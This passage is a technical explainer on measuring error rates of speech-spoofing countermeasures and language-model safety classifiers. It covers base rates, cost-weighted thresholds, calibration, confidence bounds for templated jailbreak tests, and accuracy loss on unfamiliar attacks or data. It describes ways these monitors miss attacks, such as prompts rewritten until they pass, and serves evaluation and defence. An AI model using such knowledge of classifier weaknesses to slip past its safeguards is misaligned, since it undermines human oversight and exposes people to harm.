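$$\beta = \frac{1 \times 0.99999}{100 \times 0.00001} \approx 1{,}000.$$

The filter should now block an answer only if the evidence is at least about 1,000 times as likely to appear in a harmful exchange as in a harmless one. The odds against an exchange being harmful start at about 100,000 to 1, and evidence of that strength reduces them to 100 to 1. At those odds, the filter blocks 100 harmless answers for each harmful one. Letting a harmful answer through is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so the two errors balance. With weaker evidence, blocking does more harm than it prevents.

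### What a low base rate does to the flags

Suppose this chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Filter A would detect 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly block 0.05% of the others. Filter B would miss 3.3% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly block 3.3% of the others, like a leading speech countermeasure at its EER threshold. The last row of the table gives each false reject a weight of 1 and each false accept a weight of 100.

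| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 0 | 95 | 97 |
| Harmful answers let through | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 0 | 5,000 | 330,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | n/a | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| Total daily cost | 10,000 | 5,500 | 330,300 |

Filter A cuts the total weighted error almost in half, although fewer than 2% of its blocks are right, because the 95 harmful answers it stops, at 100 units each, outweigh the 5,000 harmless ones it blocks, at one unit each. With these weights, a filter is better than no filter as long as more than about one block in a hundred is right. Filter B stops two more harmful answers a day than filter A but blocks 325,000 more harmless ones. Its total weighted error is 33 times that of having no filter, although its EER would have placed it among the best systems in ASVspoof 5.

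An operator could still use filter B by raising its threshold. If its scores follow the bell curves of the first example, it could catch 65 of the 100 harmful answers while blocking only 0.05% of harmless ones. The daily cost would then be about 8,500 units, slightly lower than with no filter. Filter B's EER would have to fall from 3.3% to roughly 0.7% to match filter A.

The false-reject rate of filter A is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues ran their current system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly blocked. The first Constitutional Classifiers did much worse: Sharma and colleagues found that they refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations. At that rate, there would be 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million exchanges.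 Neither study established how many real exchanges were harmful, and the 95% detection rate in the example is an assumption.

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. Even if a detector catches all of them and raises only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, one in three of its alarms is false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate makes much less difference. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 67%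 to 58%.

Axelsson worried that a security officer who finds nearly every alarm false will soon ignore them all. An automatic block doesn't depend on anyone's attention, which is why filter A can be worthwhile even though 98% of its blocks are wrong. The share of correct flags matters much more when a flag sends a conversation to a human reviewer or leads to an account suspension, because false flags wear out the reviewer's patience and put innocent people under suspicion.

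A filter's flags can look far more reliable in a test than they would be in real traffic, because test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful material. With the same error rates, 97% of filter B's flags are right if half the items are harmful, 77% if 10% are, 23% if 1% are, and only the 0.03% in the table if one in 100,000 is. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore reports the share of right flags at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates this share from pessimistic estimates of both error rates, since a test that happened to produce no false flags would otherwise suggest that every flag is right. Those base rates may suit the moderation of rude comments, but for weapons questions even the lowest is a thousand times the rate in the example.

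### Who bears the errors, and who sets the costs

Somebody has to supply the formula's base rate and cost ratio. *t-DCF* uses the example of an imaginary bank where one call in a thousand is a spoof and a false accept is ten times as costly as a false reject. The cost ratio is the same as in ASVspoof 5, but the lower base rate raises $\beta$ from 1.9 to about 100. The paper points out that nobody can measure the true frequency of spoofing, because anyone who could reliably detect and count the attacks would not need a better countermeasure. The base rate therefore has to be assumed, and lowering it fiftyfold means that about fifty times as much evidence is needed to turn a caller away.

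A bank is well placed to weigh false accepts against false rejects, because it sets the threshold and stands to lose money when a fraudster gets in. A false reject is mostly an inconvenience to the customer, who can usually answer security questions or talk to an employee instead. A bank with a good fallback can therefore use a strict threshold. False rejects do more harm when a bank has closed its branches and cut its telephone staff, even if it uses the same software.

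Security standards often cap one type of error instead of assigning a weight to each. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, a revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines tightened the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Developers then try to reject as few genuine users as possible within that limit. The cap covers one person passing as another, not synthetic voices.

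Developers of language-model filters tend to cap the rate of false rejects. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and then measured how well attackers got through. This is convenient because ordinary conversations are plentiful and almost all harmless, whereas the rate of false accepts depends on how inventive the attackers are. But it means that the developer chooses how many harmless answers to block and accepts whatever number of harmful answers gets through as a result, whereas the biometric rule fixes the false-accept rate first.

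In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that check prompts for signs of a cyberattack. To choose the threshold, they gave the false-reject rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the false-accept rate on attacks ($\beta = 10$). They say they chose this weighting because real attacks are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, it would imply that missing an attack is about 10,000 times as bad as flagging an innocent prompt. If one in 1,000 were an attack, the implied ratio would be only about 100.

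When comparing the finished classifiers, Kramár and colleagues gave harmless security questions, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, one twenty-fifth the weight of ordinary prompts. They considered it acceptable to flag a few of these questions, but almost never acceptable to flag ordinary requests. In line with that preference, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, while missing 8.6% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to do the same job, missed the same share of attacks but flagged 0.3% of the coding prompts and 14.1% of the security questions. Both classifiers mostly inconvenience people who study or work in security, including those who defend against attacks.

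A low average false-reject rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. If a filter blocks 5% of the harmless requests from one user in a hundred and none from anybody else, and everyone sends the same number, its overall false-reject rate is 0.05%. People who write about marginalised groups may also be affected more than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that safety classifiers are often too sensitive to content about these groups. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments that contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Raising the threshold would have let more of these comments through, along with more abuse, but would not have removed the bias.

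In everyday chat, a false accept might be a crude joke or an insulting reply. The reader is usually the user, who can close the window or complain. A wrongly refused answer is roughly as much of a nuisance. If one reply in a hundred is objectionable and letting it through is twice as bad as refusing a good one, $\beta$ is about 50, so a filter should block a reply only on fairly strong evidence. A service for children could reasonably treat a false accept as much worse.

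For weapons-related questions, false accepts and false rejects harm different people. A false accept gives a user the forbidden answer they wanted and may hurt people outside the conversation. False rejects affect students, chemists and biologists, who can complain to the developer or switch to a competitor. Potential victims of an attack give the developer no such feedback, so a developer who responded only to customers would set the blocking threshold too high.

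The expected harm from a false accept is also very hard to estimate here. It is the damage an attack would do, multiplied by the chance that this particular answer leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Most people who obtain such an answer will never act on it, and many who try will fail. Someone who multiplies a small chance by a moderate loss might arrive at the earlier ratio of 100, but someone who has an epidemic in mind might say 100,000, which lowers $\beta$ from 1,000 to 1. For a filter whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, the EER threshold has the lowest expected loss when $\beta$ is 1. Filter B would then be at the right setting, even though it blocked 330,000 harmless answers to stop 97 harmful ones.

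Two people can thus agree on the base rate and every test result and still disagree a thousandfold about how much evidence justifies a block. Developers can make this disagreement matter less by reducing the number of harmless answers at risk of being blocked, for instance with a constitution as narrow as the one Sharma and colleagues used. The formula also becomes less trustworthy at such extreme settings. It weights every false reject equally, but a chatbot that refused one harmless request in thirty would probably lose many of its users to competitors with weaker filters, and some of the harmful requests would move to those competitors too.

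## How far can a measured error rate be trusted?

The costs calculated above depend on two error rates, which have to be estimated from a finite test. These estimates can mislead even if future traffic closely resembles the test data. A user might not have been able to pick the best-performing threshold before seeing the test results, and thousands of test items may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

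### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a countermeasure gives ten genuine recordings scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and ten spoofs scores between 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.75 would make no errors, but a bank that had chosen 0.5 in advance would accept all ten spoofs. The detector discriminates perfectly because it scores every genuine recording above every spoof, but its scores are poorly calibrated and can't be read as probabilities. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on spoofing countermeasures, describes good calibration as meaning that about 90% of the recordings given a 90% probability of being genuine are genuine.

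The equal error rate (EER) measures only discrimination, meaning how well a detector's scores separate the two classes. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that the EER stays the same under any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. If a developer halves every score and the threshold, the detector accepts the same recordings and has the same error rates, whatever the original threshold. A detector whose scores are all far too high can therefore have an excellent EER.

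Speech researchers prefer to express calibrated scores as log-likelihood ratios (LLRs):

$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{bona fide})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{spoofed})}$$

An LLR of 0 favours neither side, and an LLR of 2.2 means that the score is nine times as likely to come from genuine speech as from a spoof. A recording with an LLR of 2.2 has a 90% chance of being genuine if half of all recordings are spoofs, and a 99.4% chance if only one in twenty is. Unlike a probability, the LLR doesn't depend on the base rate, so the developer can report it and leave the base rate and costs to the user.

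The blocking rule then rejects any recording whose LLR is below $-\ln\beta$, a threshold that can be set without test data. With the ASVspoof 5 weight of $\beta = 1.90$, the threshold is −0.64. For the imaginary bank with one spoof in a thousand calls, $\beta$ is about 100 and the threshold is −4.6.

Wang and colleagues use this to separate two versions of the detection cost function (DCF). The minimum DCF is the lowest value the function reaches at any threshold on the evaluation data, and finding it requires the correct labels. The actual DCF is the value at the threshold $-\ln\beta$. The difference between them measures the loss from poor calibration at that threshold. A high actual DCF alone doesn't show whether the problem is discrimination or calibration. Improving discrimination may take a new architecture and months of work, while rescaling the scores to fix calibration is usually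 quick.

Another measure, the calibration cost $C_{llr}$, summarises the quality of the scores over all possible thresholds. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to this one, where $s$ is a recording's score and $N_b$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of bona fide and spoofed recordings:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{\text{bona fide}}\log_2\left(1+e^{-s}\right)+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{spoofed}}\log_2\left(1+e^{s}\right)\right]$$

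A genuine recording with a score of 3 contributes 0.07 to its sum. One with a score of −3 contributes 4.4, and one with a score of −10 contributes 14.4, so confident mistakes raise $C_{llr}$ sharply. Lower values are better, and a detector that gives every recording a score of 0 has a $C_{llr}$ of exactly 1.

### T45 and T27

T45, Chen and colleagues' system, had the lowest minimum detection cost function (DCF) in ASVspoof 5's open condition. But at the preset threshold, it performed no better than no countermeasure at all.

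Wang and colleagues compared T45, the best detector in the competition, with another leading entry, T27. They varied the assumed base rate of spoofs from 0.1% to 99.9%, which moves the preset threshold from −4.6 to 9.2, and computed the cost of each system's decisions. T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, probably because the system produced probabilities. It therefore accepted every recording at any threshold below 0, including the challenge's own threshold of −0.64, and rejected every recording at any threshold above 1. With the challenge's costs, thresholds between 0 and 1 correspond to base rates between about 9% and 21%, so T45 treated all recordings alike at any base rate outside that range.

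Its $C_{llr}$ was poor for the same reason. Even a flawless detector that gave every genuine recording a 1 and every spoof a 0 would have a $C_{llr}$ of 0.73. T27 had a $C_{llr}$ of 0.2, and its costs were low across the same range of thresholds. Its builders had calibrated the scores with logistic regression, which fits a scale and an offset to labelled examples so that the scores approximate LLRs.

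Wang and colleagues then corrected much of T45's miscalibration by applying the logit function, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, to its scores. This function turns a probability of 0.99 into 4.6, 0.5 into 0, and 0.01 into −4.6. T45's costs fell sharply and came closer to those of an ideally calibrated version. Its ranking of the recordings did not change, so neither did its minimum DCF. The competition ranked entries by minimum DCF, so teams had little reason to calibrate. Wang and colleagues suggest that future editions may rank entries by a measure sensitive to calibration.

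The logit is only a demonstration, because it requires scores that are already probabilities. It also leaves the base rate of the training data in the score. ASVspoof 5's training set has almost nine spoofs for every genuine recording, so a network trained on it without correction would give LLRs about 2.2 too low. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, corrected for this ratio and still found large errors. It then fitted a logistic regression to the scores on the ASVspoof 5 development data. Unlike the first detector in the table, the second uses a pretrained speech model.

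| Detector | Calibrated? | $C_{llr}$, development | $C_{llr}$, evaluation | Actual DCF, development | Actual DCF, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No | 4.143 | 5.919 | 0.741 | 0.887 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.538 | 0.914 | 0.283 | 0.723 |
| SSL-MHFA | No | 0.403 | 1.279 | 0.121 | 0.417 |
| SSL-MHFA | Yes | 0.076 | 0.564 | 0.047 | 0.224 |

Calibration nearly halved the second detector's actual DCF on the evaluation data, but the result was still almost five times as high as on the development data. Some of that gap is a loss of discrimination, because the evaluation set contains different attacks. A detector with a $C_{llr}$ above 1 can still rank recordings usefully. In the table, rescaling alone lowered SSL-MHFA's $C_{llr}$ from 1.279 to 0.564, so its ranking must already have been useful. Wang and colleagues equate a value above 1 with tossing a coin, which is fair if the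 user relies on the scores without calibrating them.

Customers ask how many errors a verifier will make, which error curves alone don't show but good calibration makes it possible to answer. In *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021), Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart show that a perfectly calibrated system's overall error rate is never higher than its EER, and never higher than the share of the rarer kind of trial. If such a system has an EER of 3.3% and one call in a thousand is a spoof, at most one decision in a thousand is wrong, because accepting every call would already achieve that rate. These limits don't hold for a badly calibrated system. One verifier they tested had an EER of about 0.1% on very clean speech, but using its preset thresholds there gave worse results than ignoring the scores.

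### From a public dataset to real traffic

A developer can avoid using log-likelihood ratios by choosing the threshold that gives a desired error rate on reference data. Brümmer and colleagues object that this guarantees the exact rate only on the data used to set the threshold. Anthropic's classifiers are an example of how much the rate can change on other data.

Cunningham and colleagues tuned both a last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the first week after deployment, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%. The systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, so differences in what people asked those models may explain part of the gap.

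The thresholds of the language-model monitors tuned on WildChat missed in the other direction on a second collection of messages. A refusal rate below the target also has a drawback, because a developer willing to refuse 0.1% of real traffic could have lowered the exchange classifier's threshold and probably caught more attacks. Refusals are easy to count in live traffic, but counting false accepts would require labelling the conversations that got through, which nobody has done. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the rate of false accepts carried over.

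The 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers comes from a separate measurement. It counts only the refusals that the classifiers added, and the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues measured covered only chemical weapons, while the later ones covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too. The threshold rule was also looser. It allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of additional false rejects on WildChat conversations with several turns, and up to 5% on single questions. The same paper reports two other versions with very different rates:

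| System | How the developers set the threshold | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | To stop attacks, at almost any cost in refusals | About 44% |
| 2025, improved, all four weapon types | Similar method to the next row | About 1.74% |
| 2025, improved, chemical weapons only | Best detection within limits on WildChat and a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
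| Last-generation design, rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the older design's 0.38%, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the final system improves on that by only about a third. Much of the drop from 0.38% therefore probably comes from the choice of threshold. The 0.38% is also a rough estimate, because it corresponds to 19 conversations out of 5,000. If those 19 were a simple count of extra refusals, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

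### What zero errors can show

Estimates become rougher still when errors are very rare. Suppose a filter catches all 3,000 independent harmful items in a test. If the true rate of false accepts is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after $n$ independent trials without an error is about $3/n$.

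If a filter has no false accepts in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its false accept rate is 0.1%, not zero. A filter that lets through one harmful item in 2,000 would still have no false accepts in 3,000 trials 22% of the time. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error. One false accept in 3,000 trials raises the bound to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.57%. Jev, the filter that missed 3 of the 520 AdvBench requests, has a measured error rate of 0.6%. Its upper bound is about 1.5% if the requests are independent.

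Similarly, Ahmed and Imtiaz state that the lowest false match rate a biometric test can resolve is roughly one divided by the number of impostor trials. Their fingerprint data contained 14,400 impostor trials, on which a system with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would be expected to make between one and two errors on average. One more error by chance could nearly double the measured rate. Their face data contained 2 million impostor trials, on which the same system would be expected to make about 200 errors.

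### Trials that fail together

Those formulas assume that trials are independent, which they seldom are in large test sets. Ahmed and Imtiaz scored a million impostor pairs for their voice systems, but all the recordings came from 40 people. Forty people form only 780 pairs, so each pair of speakers supplied about 1,300 comparisons on average. If the system easily confuses one of the 40 voices with others, that person affects about one comparison in twenty. Ahmed and Imtiaz computed their confidence intervals by resampling pairs of recordings, and they acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty. Totals across many experiments are even less informative. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, warn that their 12 million trial evaluations reuse the same speakers' recordings under different conditions and models.

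Spoofed recordings are also grouped by attack. ASVspoof 5's main evaluation set has 542,086 of them, but only 16 kinds of attack produced them. A countermeasure that misses the traces of one synthesiser will tend to miss thousands of its recordings. The set provides a lot of evidence about those 16 attacks, but for predicting the error rate on a new kind of attack, the sample size is closer to 16.

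Prompts for testing a language-model filter often share a structure. For example, a test might use 3,000 attacks made by inserting 100 forbidden questions into each of 30 jailbreak templates. If the template alone decides whether an attack works, the test has only 30 independent trials, and catching all 3,000 attacks supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate, not 0.1%. Similarly, an attacker who submits a hundred variations of one trick makes only one independent attempt if the trick alone decides whether they work.

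Most cases lie between these extremes. If each group contains $m$ items and the correlation between the outcomes of two items in a group is $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 100 attacks per template and a correlation of only 0.1, $D$ is 10.9, so the 3,000 attacks carry about as much information as 275 independent ones.

Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that the same factor applies, for large samples, when someone uses grouped data to set a threshold. The relevant correlation measures how much items in a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. The correlation between their scores can be misleading, and Noonan constructs a case in which it is zero while the variance is 44% higher than for independent items. The effective size of a data set also depends on the threshold. In an experiment on news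 documents, 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median, and about 621 for a threshold that 95% of sentences fall below. Noonan cautions that using an effective size in a formula for independent trials gives an approximation, not a guarantee.

Using a small group of speakers can also make calibration unreliable. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) calibrated a speaker recogniser on three recordings from each of ten people. Although those 30 recordings yield 405 comparisons between different speakers, the standard method became overconfident with so few people. In court, that would mean overstating the evidence for or against a suspect.

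One remedy is to resample whole groups when computing a confidence interval. A program draws speakers at random with replacement, keeps all the recordings of each speaker drawn, recalculates the error rate, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much the error rate depends on which speakers were in the test. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, reports one interval from resampling matched examples and another from resampling its 705 speakers. The method is unstable when there are only a handful of groups.

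### A guarantee that does not assume independent pairs

*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, October 2026) concerns systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as a product or landmark. The usual way to set a threshold for false accepts is to score all pairs of different identities in a calibration set and treat the pairs as independent, even though many share an identity. A standard 95% confidence bound calculated this way should fail in 5% of calibration sets, but in Khazem's experiments it typically failed in 42% of sets with 3,000 or more identities. The failure rate rose with the size of the set because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of identities.

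Khazem's method, COVE, has no fixed threshold. It works on each new trial as follows:

1. Add the two new images to the calibration set, which has one image of each of $m$ identities.
2. Score every pair in the enlarged set. There are $N = (m+2)(m+1)/2$ of them.
3. Accept the new pair as a match only if its score ranks within the top fraction $\alpha$ of all $N$ pairs.

If the two new images show unrelated identities from the same population as the rest, their pair is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of a false accept is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any distribution of scores, so Khazem calls the guarantee distribution-free. With 1,000 calibration identities, COVE can operate at false-accept rates down to about one in 500,000. Two other methods offer the same guarantee with a threshold fixed in advance, but the better one cannot accept any pair at rates below about one in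 500. Khazem proves that some such limit is unavoidable for fixed thresholds, because an identity that resembles many others may be missing from the calibration set and appear in a trial.

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. A company has only one, and in Khazem's experiments the false-accept rate measured for a given set exceeded the promised level in a median of 46% of cases. The guarantee also requires new identities to come from the same population as the calibration set and to be photographed in the same way. When Khazem calibrated on six categories of product and tested on six others, the false-accept rate ranged from a third to two and a half times the promised level. The guarantee covers only unrelated identities that arrive by chance, not deliberate look-alikes or spoofs. At a bank, it would cover a stranger who calls in their own voice but not one who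 uses a cloned voice, though Khazem did not test faces or voices. A chatbot user who rewrites a prompt until it passes also violates the assumption of chance arrival, so red-teaming results need a different kind of analysis.

### What a report of error rates should contain

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, already asks for error rates at stated thresholds, a curve of the trade-off, and an interval of uncertainty for every value. Ahmed and Imtiaz turn it into a checklist because many papers still lead with a single summary number. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a trustworthy report of a classifier's errors would give:

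- both error rates at a threshold fixed before the test, as Zhou and Wang recommend, with the rule and the data that determined it;
- the full trade-off curve, and either $C_{llr}$ or both versions of the DCF, so that readers can tell poor ranking from poor calibration;
- the numbers of harmful and harmless items, how the testers labelled them, and which items they left out;
- the number of separate speakers, synthesisers, attackers or templates behind those items;
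- a confidence interval from resampling whole groups, and an upper bound wherever the count of errors is zero;
- for figures from live traffic, the dates, the model behind the filter, and whether the rate counts all refusals or only those the filter added.

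## What happens when the generator or the traffic changes?

Even a careful test with valid confidence intervals measures a classifier's performance only on traffic that resembles the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it processes in use. It happens when a new speech synthesiser comes out, when callers switch to a different kind of phone line, or when chatbot users write in a language the developers never tested.

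### Leading speech detectors on unfamiliar data

After ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues invited the five best teams in the open condition to test their countermeasures on other data, and four accepted. Each system scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed clips from each of six sets. One was a sample of ASVspoof 5, and four came from earlier ASVspoof challenges. The sixth, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, collected from social networks and video sites. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) as percentages.

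| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

Of the 20 error rates on unfamiliar data, only T43's on In-the-Wild is below 10%. But T43 also had the highest error rate of all on the 2019 data, about six times its rate on ASVspoof 5. The four systems' error rates on the challenge data are within about one percentage point of each other, so a buyer with only those results could not have predicted which system would do best elsewhere.

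The 2019 set was the most difficult for three of the four systems. Its fakes come from synthesisers several years older than the newest ones in ASVspoof 5, so better synthesis can't explain that result. The genuine speech was different too, because ASVspoof 5 replaced the earlier challenges' studio recordings with audiobooks read by volunteers. The test does not separate the effects of unfamiliar fakes and unfamiliar genuine speech.

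These EERs also make detectors look better than they would in real use, because each assumes a threshold chosen to balance the errors on that particular set. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, found that the right threshold depends on both the source of the genuine speech and the generator behind the fakes. A bank that kept its old threshold after either changed could therefore make many more errors of one kind than the EER would lead it to expect.

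### Retraining on more data

An obvious remedy is to train on more varied recordings. Wang and colleagues trained the same countermeasure, based on wav2vec 2.0, on every combination of the ASVspoof 2015, 2019 and 5 training sets, and tested each version on 14 collections. The last column of the table shows the results for all the test data pooled under a single threshold.

| Training data | Lowest EER on any collection | Highest EER on any collection | EER on all test data |
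|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.7% | 39.7% | 26.0% |
| 2019 | 4.2% | 34.1% | 21.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 1.5% | 25.6% | 15.2% |
| 2015 and 2019 | 3.6% | 37.5% | 23.2% |
| 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 1.6% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 1.1% | 27.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 1.7% | 26.1% | 14.1% |

Every version trained on ASVspoof 5 data did better overall than every version trained without it, and adding the 2015 data helped further. But every version had an EER of at least 25% on at least one collection. More training data did not always help. Adding the 2019 set to the best mixture raised the overall EER from 12.7% to 14.1%, and the EER on one collection, Sonar, from 15.5% to 25.6%. On Codecfake, another collection, the version trained on ASVspoof 5 alone did better than any mixture.

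The version trained only on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 2.5% on In-the-Wild. The four challenge systems, tested on a smaller sample of In-the-Wild, had EERs of 6.9% to 14.7%. Tuning for the challenge may have made those systems worse on other data. Wang and colleagues also describe later work in which researchers removed redundant or unreliable recordings from the training data. The resulting detectors matched or outperformed those trained on the full data and were better at detecting unfamiliar attacks.

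### Old synthesisers and new codecs

The averages above combine very different results for different synthesisers. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, where systems could train only on the challenge's own data, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, which uses the older unit-selection method. Two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample were among the easiest. A bank that tested its countermeasure only against the latest voice-cloning software could miss a weakness to a much older program.

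In the open condition, where nearly all the best systems used large pretrained speech models, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest was YourTTS, a publicly available voice cloner, even though it is related to a synthesiser in the training set. Its minimum detection cost was 0.33, a third of the value with no countermeasure. Even the three best closed-condition systems ranked differently from one attack to another. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that each system had learned the characteristics of particular families of fakes.

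Changes in transmission also cause errors. The organisers compressed some of the evaluation recordings, both genuine and spoofed, with several codecs. The most difficult was Encodec, a neural codec in which one network converts speech into a compact series of codes and another generates a new waveform from them. On audio that had passed through Encodec, the best closed-condition system had a minimum detection cost of 0.35, and the second best had 0.55. Pretrained models reduced the cost to below 0.2 for the three best open-condition systems, though the median for the better half of entries was still 0.26.

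According to King, the latest speech synthesisers mostly use neural codecs to produce their final waveform. A genuine call sent through such a codec can therefore share its last processing step with a fake made using one, and a detector that relies on traces of that step will confuse the two. If telephone networks adopted neural codecs, such a detector would presumably start to reject genuine callers. Wang and colleagues note that neural speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, might leave similar traces. They expect the challenge's definition of a spoof to need revision as such processing becomes common.

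### Why detectors become specialists

Training adjusts a detector to use whatever separates the real recordings from the fake ones in its training data. If all the fakes come from synthesisers whose last stage leaves small irregularities in the sound wave, a detector that relies on these irregularities will make almost no errors in training, so training will do little to teach it other cues. It will then miss fakes from a new synthesiser that doesn't leave them. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector trained on one family of synthesisers relied on narrow cues, such as breaks in the phase of the wave, and did worse on speech from eight newer systems.

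The genuine recordings can mislead a detector in a similar way. If they all come from audiobooks, it may learn to treat the sound of an audiobook as a sign of a human voice. Wang and colleagues point out that uniform recordings also have an advantage, because when genuine and fake speech share recording conditions, traces of synthesis are the main difference left to learn. Pham and colleagues instead balanced the sources of genuine speech against the generators in their training data, and report that this was the key to good results on other datasets.

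King traces the problem to known fakes, because using them to choose features, fine-tune or train a classifier makes a detector more specific to them. Speech from unfamiliar methods is the hardest to detect, even when its quality is poor. One alternative is to rely mainly on genuine speech. Spoofprint, for example, learns its features from genuine recordings alone and uses fakes only to fit a small final step. This kind of detector must still handle changes in genuine speech, such as a new codec.

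### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Large pretrained models are trained on far more speech than any collection of labelled fakes contains, and they help detectors cope with unfamiliar data, as the results for MaryTTS and Encodec show. But all four systems in the cross-dataset test used a pretrained model, either wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, and their EERs still rose from about 4% to between 7% and 27%.

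*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own audio detector, collects similar results from other researchers. A detector that combined wav2vec 2.0 with the AASIST back end had an EER of 3.54% on test recordings from the SpeechFake dataset when it was trained on part of that dataset, and 23.78% when it was trained on ASVspoof 2019 instead. On a multilingual collection of speech from the internet, a related design had EERs from 27.65% to 49.40%, depending on its training data, where random guessing would give 50%.

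The pretrained model was the same in each comparison, so the differences come from the labelled examples. Pretraining gives a detector a good representation of speech, but the labelled data determine which parts of it the detector uses to identify fakes. King warns that fine-tuning a pretrained model on fakes can improve accuracy on familiar synthesisers but reduce it on others. Adjusting only a small number of parameters lowers this risk.

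### Text classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Classifiers for language models have the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. The usual test holds back some examples from each dataset. Fomin also held back whole datasets, one at a time, to test the probe on a dataset it had not been trained on.

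In the usual test, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen malicious prompt had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When whole datasets were held out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC of probes on three other models fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

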